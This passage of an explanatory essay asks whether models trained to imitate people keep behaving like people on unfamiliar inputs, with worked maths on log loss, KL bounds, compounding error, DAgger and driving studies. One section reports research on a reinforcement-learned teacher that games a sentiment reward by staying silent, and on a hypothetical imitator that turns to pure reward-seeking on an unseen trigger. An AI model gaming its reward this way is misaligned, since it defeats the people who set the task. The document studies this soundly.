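# Do models trained to imitate people keep behaving like people in new situations?

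## What is an imitation-trained model, and what would it mean for it to diverge from people?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of someone else acting. Each record pairs a situation with what the person did next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) contrasts this method with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for them. An imitator receives no score and learns only from the demonstrations. This is practical because showing a robot how to grasp a cup, for example, is easier than writing a formula that grades every possible grasp.

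*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes an early imitation-trained model called ALVINN, a neural network that took in data from a video camera and a laser rangefinder and learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van after less than five minutes of watching a human driver. Developers use much the same method for the first stage of training the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, except that the model learns to imitate text from a large part of the internet instead of one person's steering. Such a model learns from one collection of examples, and people then use it on inputs that the collection did not contain. Does it still behave as people would? And if a developer holds the examples, the model's ability or its inner workings fixed, does that prevent new behaviour from appearing? Both questions are too vague to answer without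 some definitions.

### How training works, with numbers

Suppose a traffic researcher records ten drivers, each approaching a light that has just turned amber, all at the same distance and speed. Six brake, three carry on and one accelerates. The model receives a description of the situation and returns a probability for each of the three actions. A neural network computes these probabilities using layers of simple connected units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the weights are the strengths of the connections. They start out random, and for this example we can assume that the untrained model gives each action a probability of one third.

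Training needs a measure of how bad that is, and the usual one is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. If the model gave the driver's actual choice a probability of 1, the loss is 0. A probability of one third costs 1.10 (in natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The training program averages this penalty over the examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes those changes and repeats. In the simplest possible model, with one adjustable score per action and a step size of 1, the first change already helps:

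| Brake / carry on / accelerate | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 (untrained) | 1.10 |
| 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.26 (after one step) | 0.99 |
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 (the drivers' own proportions) | 0.90 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 (nearly always brake) | 1.85 |

No set of probabilities gives a log loss below 0.90 on these ten drivers. A model that nearly always brakes would do well on a simple count of correct guesses, because braking is the most common action. But its log loss is worse than the untrained model's, because log loss heavily penalises the low probabilities it gave to what the other four drivers did. Log loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in which people act, bad driving included. Foster and colleagues call the demonstrator an "expert", but their theory allows the expert to behave in any way, well or badly.

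An imitation-trained model, then, is one whose training raises the probability it gives to what people actually said or did in each recorded situation.

### Steering and writing as one method

Roboticists call the procedure behavioural cloning: take the recorded situations as inputs, take the person's actions as the right answers, and fit a model to predict them. Builders of language models call theirs next-word prediction, or next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Given *n* recorded sequences of *H* tokens each, training looks for the model π that maximises

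Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁),

where *x* is the opening context of sequence *i* and *aₕ* is its *h*-th token. That is the log loss again with the sign reversed, added up over every position in every text. Read *aₕ* as a steering command and the material after the bar as what the driver could see, and the formula describes ALVINN's successors equally well. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the relation exactly: next-token prediction with log loss is a special case of behavioural cloning. What makes it special is that text involves no outside world. The next situation is just the old text with one more token on the end, whereas a car's next situation also depends on the road and the other drivers. In both settings the model's own output shapes its next input, so small mistakes can carry it into unfamiliar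 territory where it makes more of them (compounding error).

Some later robot controllers apply this identity directly by representing movements as tokens. *RT-2* (2023) describes turning a model of images and text into a robot controller, with 256 tokens of the model's vocabulary set aside as robot commands and handled in the same way as language tokens. In *MolmoAct* (2025), each movement is a row of whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the training program computes the loss on those numbers alone. *ActionPiece* (2026) proposes a better way to divide movement into tokens, then trains the robot's controller with ordinary next-token prediction. A theorem about cloned drivers can therefore apply to language models if its assumptions about the outside world still hold.

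### What training leaves behind

The training distribution is the range of situations in the researcher's data, including the amber-light recordings, and how often each situation occurs. An input is out of distribution if it is absent from that range or very rare in it. Examples would be a signal showing red and green at once or a police officer waving traffic through on red.

The edge of the training data is much harder to find for language models. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is far too much for anyone to read through to check for a given question or a similar one. Almost any long paragraph is also new as a string of words, but most of that novelty is harmless. It matters when an input differs from the training examples in a way that should change the answer.

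After training, the developer freezes the weights, and the model computes a fixed mapping from inputs to output probabilities, called its learned function. Given a description of the broken signal, this function produces three probabilities, just as it does for the ordinary amber light. But the loss never included a driver's choice at a broken signal, so the training data did not directly determine those probabilities. They depend on what the model learned from other situations and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

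Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against drawing conclusions about the learned function from the training objective. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about offspring. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the model but doesn't describe the computation inside it. The essay's best evidence is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents features of the task as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation, a method that the log loss doesn't specify. This supports the claim that the objective leaves the mechanism open, but gives much less support to the essay's further suggestion that the mechanism looks like ordinary human thinking at a higher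 level, since the same objective could also produce a mechanism unlike human thinking.

### One person, the average person, or everybody

A model can match people in at least three senses. It can predict what a particular person will do, such as that one driver, late for a flight, will accelerate. It can get the average or the most common action right. Or it can reproduce the full distribution of actions, such as a six-to-three-to-one split among three actions. A model that succeeds in one sense may fail in another, and the recent literature on language models as stand-ins for survey respondents has many such cases.

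Take averages against spread. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a comparison of models with human answers about brands and promotions, several models tracked which combinations people found more attractive, with correlations above 0.85. On the quantities people would buy, no model matched the human spread as well as a simple baseline did. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) puts a size on the narrowing: in two large collections of studies, the standard deviation of the models' answers was typically 0.49 and 0.63 of the human one. (Part of the second figure may come from the set-up, because the researchers ran GPT-4.1 at a setting that always returns its likeliest answer.)

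Individuals are harder still to imitate. "Digital twins" are models supplied with a detailed record of one person, and *Mind the Gaps* (2026) collects results on them. In one study, the twins reached 87.7 per cent of the human ceiling (roughly how well people reproduce their own earlier answers). On new material, though, twins' answers correlated only about 0.20 with those of the people they copied, and drifted back towards the population mean.

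Log loss is useful here because it penalises a model for getting the spread of responses wrong and rewards real knowledge of the individual. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts, on top of a description of the situation, barely changed the result, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations.

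### Today's leading models are only partly imitators

Developers build a modern language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. It trains the model to predict the next token of text, and the result is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes both objectives as sums of log probabilities of the next token. If people wrote the replies, fine-tuning still trains the model to imitate people.

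In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the aim as maximising E[R(x)], the expected reward R over outputs x that the model generates, an objective that includes no human examples. If the amber-light model is rewarded for arriving early, training will make it more likely to accelerate, even though only one driver in ten did.

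The training stages also mix. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. The second round of fine-tuning uses the same loss as imitation training, but its examples are the best outputs of the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Pretraining data is no longer purely human either. OpenAI lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For the final stages, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

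Binz and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models after post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. The post-trained versions predicted human responses less well in almost every pairing, though the average drop was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons in bargaining and other games played over many rounds. In one-shot games and simple lotteries, the post-trained models predicted human choices better.

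So when GPT-6 Astra or Claude does something no person would do, imitation training may not be the cause. Base models and models fine-tuned only on human choices give clearer evidence of its effects.

### The two questions, stated exactly

Write p(a | s) for the share of people who would take action *a* in situation *s*, and q(a | s) for the probability that the model gives to that action. Training pulls q towards p on average over the training distribution. The first question is whether q stays close to p when *s* lies outside that distribution, and whether the gap shrinks or grows as models become more capable. To diverge from people is to have a large gap. (For a single person, read p as that person's own probabilities.)

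A model can diverge from people without making a mistake. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model playing the game-theoretic equilibrium would predict real players badly, because real players systematically depart from it. Researchers also can't always measure p. They can put people in front of a broken traffic signal and count what they do, but they can't put people in the position of a program that reads ten thousand pages in a minute or runs as a thousand copies, so they can't directly test the claim that a model in that position acts "as a person would".

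The second question is whether holding something fixed is enough to prevent new behaviour, meaning a kind of action that the model had not shown in earlier testing or use. The answer depends greatly on what the developer holds fixed. Two training runs on the same data can produce different functions, because the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the length of training can still vary. Fixing the capability level means only that scores on some chosen set of tests stay the same, and two models with equal scores can act quite differently in situations the tests don't cover. Fixing the weights is by far the strongest condition, because the same input then always yields the same probabilities.

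A model's behaviour can change while its weights are frozen, because its inputs change. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes how new observations and stored memories change a robot's next action while its parameters stay the same. A rare action is also more likely to appear the more times the model is run. A program usually picks the model's answer at random according to the output probabilities, so an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 100 test runs and is nearly certain to appear in 100,000.

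The amount of computation spent on each answer can also change. A reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps applies the same function to a growing text, once per token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation during use. Finally, developers change the tools, memory, filters and other software they connect to a model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block tasks in certain high-risk fields. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users, so it could answer a vetted biologist's request that Fable would block.

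## What does a good match on human data guarantee?

Suppose a developer trains the amber-light model and its log loss on fresh recordings comes close to the lowest possible value. That alone is enough to prove, in a few lines, a limit on how differently the model and the drivers behave. The proof's conditions need more attention than its conclusion, because people rarely use a model under exactly those conditions.

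### From log loss to percentage points

With p for the human probabilities and q for the model's, as before, the model's expected log loss in a situation *s* splits into two parts:

−Σₐ p(a | s) log q(a | s) = −Σₐ p(a | s) log p(a | s) + Σₐ p(a | s) log [p(a | s) / q(a | s)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of the human behaviour, the unpredictability that no model can remove. For the ten drivers it is 0.90, so no set of probabilities gave a lower loss. The second part is the excess loss, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(p‖q). It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human ones and positive otherwise. The untrained model had a loss of 1.10, so its divergence from the drivers was 0.20 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

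Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a statement about behaviour. For any action or set of actions *A*,

|p(A | s) − q(A | s)| ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

For the untrained model, the right-hand side is 0.32, which is the limit on the gap. The largest actual gap is 0.27, because 60 per cent of the drivers braked and the model gave braking a probability of 33 per cent. After one training step, the limit drops to 0.22 and the actual gap to 0.17. If further training reduced the divergence to 0.0002 nats, the limit would be √0.0001, or 0.01. The model's probability for any action would then be within one percentage point of the share of drivers who took it.

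Developers measure loss as an average over many situations. The inequality also holds for averages, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. So if the average divergence over the training distribution is 0.0002 nats, the average gap is at most one percentage point. The gap in an individual situation can be larger than that if gaps in other situations are smaller.

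The developer has to measure the loss on held-out examples, since a large network can score well on its own training examples by memorising them. We could calculate the entropy for the ten drivers because they all faced the same situation. But most long passages of text occur only once, so a developer who measures a loss of 2 nats per token can't tell from that figure how much of it is human unpredictability and how much is the model's error.

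KL divergence also multiplies each log ratio by the human probability, so it penalizes a model heavily for ruling out things people do and very little for allowing things they never do. If no driver ever reverses at an amber light and the model does so with probability δ, the divergence can be as small as −log(1 − δ), which is roughly δ when δ is small. An excess of 0.0002 nats is therefore compatible with the model reversing once in 5,000 approaches, which a short round of tests would probably miss.

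### Inputs that were rare in training

Suppose that one training input in a million shows a broken signal, and that a city installs the model in a district where one input in a hundred does. Broken signals then count 10,000 times as much in the district's average as in the developer's. If the model behaves as no driver would at every broken signal, this adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the average gap in training but a whole percentage point in the district, all of it at the junctions with broken signals.

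An average divergence of 0.0002 nats over all signals is also compatible with an average of 200 nats on broken signals, and Pinsker's inequality stops being informative at 2 nats. A held-out test of 10,000 examples would probably miss the problem, because it has about a 1 per cent chance of including a broken signal.

The guarantee still holds in a weaker form when the mix of inputs changes mildly. If no kind of input is more than twice as common in use as it was in training, the average gap can at most double. A huge training set also helps in practice with rare inputs, since a millionth of 10 trillion tokens is still 10 million tokens, from which a model could learn a lot. But good behaviour on those inputs depends on what the model learned about them, and the average loss gives almost no evidence of that. For inputs with no weight in training, the guarantee puts no limit on the gap.

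Robotics provides an example of an input missing from the human data. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of controller to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 attempts on the real arm. The controller with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of its 110 attempts, and in 96 per cent of them the arm never left its resting position. The held-out error didn't measure this failure because the person who recorded the demonstrations always moved the arm. Cutting the idle moments from the start of the training recordings raised the success rate from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70.

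The errors in this study are distances between actions, not log losses, and Cowling scored some controllers over longer stretches than others, but SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly. Their held-out errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38 and 73 per cent. Almost all of that difference came from whether the arm started moving. Among attempts in which SmolVLA's arm moved, lower held-out error correlated with more success (rank correlation −0.81). So held-out error was informative about situations like those in the demonstrations, as expected from the arithmetic.

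### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The world supplies broken signals, but a model can also bring unfamiliar inputs on itself. In step-by-step prediction the tester puts the car back on the human driver's path after every guess. In a free-running simulation nobody does. (The distinction matters equally for Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, which researchers have tested both ways.)

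Suppose the model picks a different action from the driver in a fraction ε of the situations that drivers reach, and a journey takes *H* steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε, and it can spoil all the remaining steps, so the expected number of wrong actions is at most about εH²/2. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If each step carries a penalty of at most 1, the imitator's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a journey of 100 steps, the model would make 0.1 mistakes on average along the driver's own route, but the bound allows an extra penalty of 10. On a journey of 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, so it doesn't rule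 out a mistake at every step.

That is a ceiling, and many tasks stay far below it. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no better bound holds in general, because in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length. They also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

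1. Train a model on human demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the bound becomes *uHε* plus a constant. *ε* is the error rate on the situations the models themselves reached during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. When a car drifts within its lane, a competent driver can correct this in a second or two, so *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the journey. When a car goes over a cliff, *u* is as large as *H* and DAgger's advantage disappears.

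Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert didn't help the ordinary imitator, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck up against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

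### What log loss changes

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound made plain imitation look inherently worse than DAgger for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the difference came from counting errors one step at a time. Log loss adds up over all the steps of a demonstration, so minimising it amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole journeys. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

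(expert's expected score) − (imitator's expected score) ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies from which training chooses, and *R* is the highest total score a journey can earn. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 10,000 demonstrations, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.01, the imitator loses at most about 1 per cent of *R*, whether the journey has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step earns its own point then *R* grows with *H*, and the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger.

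The proof uses the fact that the driver and the model follow the same route until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere on a journey is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so the analyst can measure it on human journeys and apply it to the model's journeys.

This doesn't help a model with a fixed error per step. The divergence between whole journeys is the sum of the divergences at each step along human journeys, so an excess of 0.0002 nats per step becomes 0.02 nats over 100 steps. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of any event along the way to differ by up to 10 percentage points. Over 10,000 steps the sum is 2 nats, and the inequality sets no limit. Foster and colleagues' bound avoids this growth because it holds the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from.

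Their result has other conditions that people may not meet. Human drivers aren't consistent, and when an expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of *H* if every step counts towards the score. DAgger doesn't improve on that worst case. The candidate policies must also include the expert's own, an assumption known as realizability. Nobody knows whether any neural network's candidate policies include a given human driver's. Foster and colleagues' experiments satisfied the assumption by design, because the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture. The imitator did no worse on longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did get worse with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attributed to longer strings requiring a more complicated expert.

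If a driver always turns the wheel by exactly 3 degrees and the model always turns it by 3.01, the cars follow nearly the same path. Yet the two are as different as possible by the measures in Foster and colleagues' proof, because their actions never coincide. Changing the measure would not fully solve the problem. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which disturbances die away by themselves. They proved that on these tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings still makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. The recordings fit two possible versions of the physics, and no such imitator can copy the expert closely while keeping both versions stable.

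Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid exponential growth in errors. Their tests favoured controllers that commit to several actions at a time and those whose randomness depends on the situation. Even plain imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth. Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so this particular result doesn't apply to them.

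### The gap on the road

Driving models can do well when they plan from situations a human driver reached, but much worse when they drive themselves. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 junction turns from three photorealistic simulators built from real driving data. Four of the released models it tested already had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark in which models make a short driving plan from situations a human driver had reached. On NAVSIM's turns, 86 to 95 per cent of these models' plans passed a strict rule. When the four models drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed 9 to 68 per cent, under a more lenient rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

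Small errors in direction explain a good part of this. Inside junctions, one model's planned path strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of video frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12 per cent when it planned from its own. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Gao and colleagues corrected the models' plans by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, which turned about half of the failed turns they tried it on into passes.

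They then applied DAgger to an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on driving logs raised its pass rate on one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and training while it drove raised it to 76. Part of the gain came from examples of situations the model had reached by itself. Without them, the final rate was 9 points lower on that simulator, and 14 and 15 points lower on the other two.

Compounding error explains only part of the gap. Two of the four models were trained with rule-based scores as well as human driving, so they are not pure imitators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, lists further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Step-by-step tests often penalise sensible alternatives to what the human did and leave out the reactions of other road users, while simulators have quirks of their own. Within one family of models, better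 prediction can still be a sign of better driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which prediction loss and driving failures followed a power law as data and computing power grew, though the relationship did not hold across architectures. But in *Lao Siji* (2026), the version trained longest on recordings had the smallest prediction error in its family and also added the most at-fault failures when it drove.

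People also act on information a model doesn't have. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied controllers that receive only the last frame or two of video and learn from demonstrators who remember more. In their experiments, the demonstrators' use of memory affected how best to run the controllers much more than compounding error did. The basic guarantee misses this because the "human probabilities" in the formula are averages over everyone who faced the same *visible* input. Frame by frame, a person who pauses for two seconds and then moves looks like someone who moves at random moments, so a model can match every frame's probabilities and still wait far too long. A language model that reads the whole conversation has less of this problem, though it still doesn't have access to what the writer was thinking.

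### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

DAgger needs a person to label situations that the model has already reached by mistake, and its analysis assumes that the task can be restarted each time, which is impossible if a car has driven off a cliff. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed for a world that never resets. When the imitator is unsure, it leaves the decision to the human.

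The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the human chooses actions, each with a prior weight. Whenever the human acts, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the action well. At each step, the imitator keeps a leading group of hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to this group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the group assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the human chooses the action instead.

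Here is a broken signal with two leading hypotheses that disagree:

| | Brake | Carry on | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Imitator's own probability | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.30, so the imitator asks the driver 70 per cent of the time. At an ordinary amber light, the recordings would have led both hypotheses to nearly the same probabilities, so the imitator would hardly ever ask.

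The theorem needs three assumptions. The true description of the human must be on the list, with prior weight *w*. The designer must set α below *w*. Neither the world nor the human can react differently depending on who chose an action. The theorem does not require the world to restart, or the human to be consistent or to behave the same way over time.

Under these assumptions, the true hypothesis stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the human's, because the imitator takes the minimum over a group that includes the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the expected value of Σθₜ³, summed over all time, is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t* and |A| is the number of possible actions. For this sum to be finite, the probability of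 asking must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

Their main bound concerns bad events. Suppose the human, acting alone, would cause some event within *t* steps with probability *b*. With the true hypothesis in the leading group throughout, the imitator causes it with probability at most

t²C / [log(t²C / 27b) − 3 log log(1 + t^⅔ C^⅓ / (3b^⅓))]³

This limit shrinks as *b* shrinks, and it is zero if the human would never cause the event. But it shrinks slowly, because *b* appears only inside logarithms, and the constants are enormous. With three actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, *C* is about 7 quadrillion. The bound is therefore useless for an accident that a human would cause once in a thousand journeys, but strong for things a human would never do.

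The imitator did far better in a small simulation than these constants would suggest. It took over a travel agent's job of choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Roughly 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the agent about 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

A list of half a million is tiny. To plausibly contain a human being, a list would need something like all computer programs up to a great length, and there are already about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Limiting the list to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but the list is still far too long to use in practice. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights and doesn't rank the alternatives that fit the data equally well. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the true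 human will often not be on any list one could write down, and that they have no general advice on estimating *w*, which is needed to choose α safely.

### Rewarding a model while holding it close to an imitator

When developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to how far the new policy strays from the original imitator:

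maximise E[R] − β · KL(new policy ‖ imitator)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a textbook account in which the policy is penalized for raising the probability of responses that the original imitator made unlikely. The best solution multiplies the imitator's probability for each output by exp(R/β), so high-reward outputs become more likely and the rest less likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The hope is that a policy tied to an imitator of people will avoid anything people would never do.

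In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a policy close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the human. Imitation training makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty during reinforcement learning keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small. Safety depends on KL(policy ‖ human), which can be large even when the other two are small. Suppose a human driver never reverses at an amber light, and an imitator does so 1 per cent of the time but otherwise matches the human. The divergence from human to imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator pays no penalty, yet its divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes reverses and the human never does.

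As the data grow, the imitator's stray 1 per cent vanishes in familiar situations, but in new ones a careful Bayesian imitator should keep some probability on actions the human would never take, because it has no evidence against them. Suppose its hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. For every program that describes a driver, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until a signal first shows red and green at once, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If no recording contains such a signal, both programs fit the recordings equally well, however many there are. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, so when the broken signal appears, the imitator gives pure reward-seeking a probability of roughly one in a million.

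If a Bayesian imitator gives a weight of one in a million to a program that predicts strange actions, this hardly matters while the imitator acts alone. But reinforcement learning can make those actions nearly certain, for a penalty of log(1,000,000), or about 14 nats. After the first few strange actions, the imitator shifts its weight towards the program that predicted them, so further strange actions add almost nothing to the penalty.

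The paper's first theorem applies to any reward function and any event that hasn't happened yet. Once the event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest reward attainable, by the imitator's own estimate of how the world works, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. That limit depends on the lengths of a few programs, chiefly those that define the reward and the event, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

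The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. It also concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run. Its relevance to real networks depends on whether they hedge in a similar way, which the experiment was meant to check.

#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a second policy to play the teacher and rewarded it according to how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation, at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, instead of using the usual penalty for divergence.

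When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum score, and a silent conversation left room for many such replies. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, a change that likewise added to the divergence only once. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less completely. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

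A model that always does something the original model does once in about 22,000 conversations diverges from the original by 10 nats, by the arithmetic above. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a hesitant student with repeated silence. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no human data to test it. Their experiment supports, in one model and one task, the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can require only a small divergence from the original model. It doesn't test the claim that the policies with the *highest* rewards are simple, as they acknowledge, and a silent chatbot is very different from the dangerous strategies that motivate the theorem.

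For developers, the total divergence over a conversation is a better figure to track than the average per token. Longer conversations with the same total allowance have a lower average, but the teacher's silences were about as frequent in them as in shorter conversations when the allowance was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20.

#### Proposed repairs and replies

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator in the penalty with the one that asks for help. While the true hypothesis is in the leading group, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any limit on divergence from it is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the human, and the policy can't do anything the human would never do. The policy has to be free to stop and ask for help, and all the difficulties of computing the imitator remain. Using several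 trained networks as a stand-in for the leading group might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the networks could all be wrong in the same way. They also concede that a limit this strict could hold back a system that might otherwise far exceed human performance.

When Cohen, Hutter and colleagues posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the weaker part, arguing that a system that can work out from past rewards what will earn reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would look like there. Another replied that rewards carry over further than behaviour does. A person can recognise a cure for malaria as a success even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. The second commenter seems right, but the freedom to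 reach ordinary goals by unusual means is much of what makes reinforcement learning useful, and a penalty for unhuman behaviour is meant to restrict that freedom.

Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, and proposed checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal, as well as checking it token by token. A summary of the teacher's silence would look odd, but nobody in the discussion tested whether this check works in general.

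*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries a different fix, making the reward model cautious instead of the imitator. With an ordinary learned reward, the policy did much better with the KL penalty than without it, so the penalty helps in practice even if it guarantees little. With a reward model trained to give cautious, low estimates, the policy did better with no penalty at all. This approach may stop a policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward, but without the penalty, nothing keeps the policy close to human behavior, so it could use methods that people wouldn't.

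## What decides a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data?

Suppose a researcher records people adding numbers of one, two or three digits in their heads, then trains a model on their answers. People slip in about 1 per cent of columns, so about 1, 2 and 3 per cent of their answers are wrong at the three lengths. The model might learn to add as a person would, with the same chance of a slip in every column, or it might learn to add correctly but allow a 2 per cent chance of a wrong answer at any length. (Without that allowance, a single human slip would make its log loss infinite.) If the records contain equally many sums of each length, the average log losses of these two functions differ by less than 0.002 nats.

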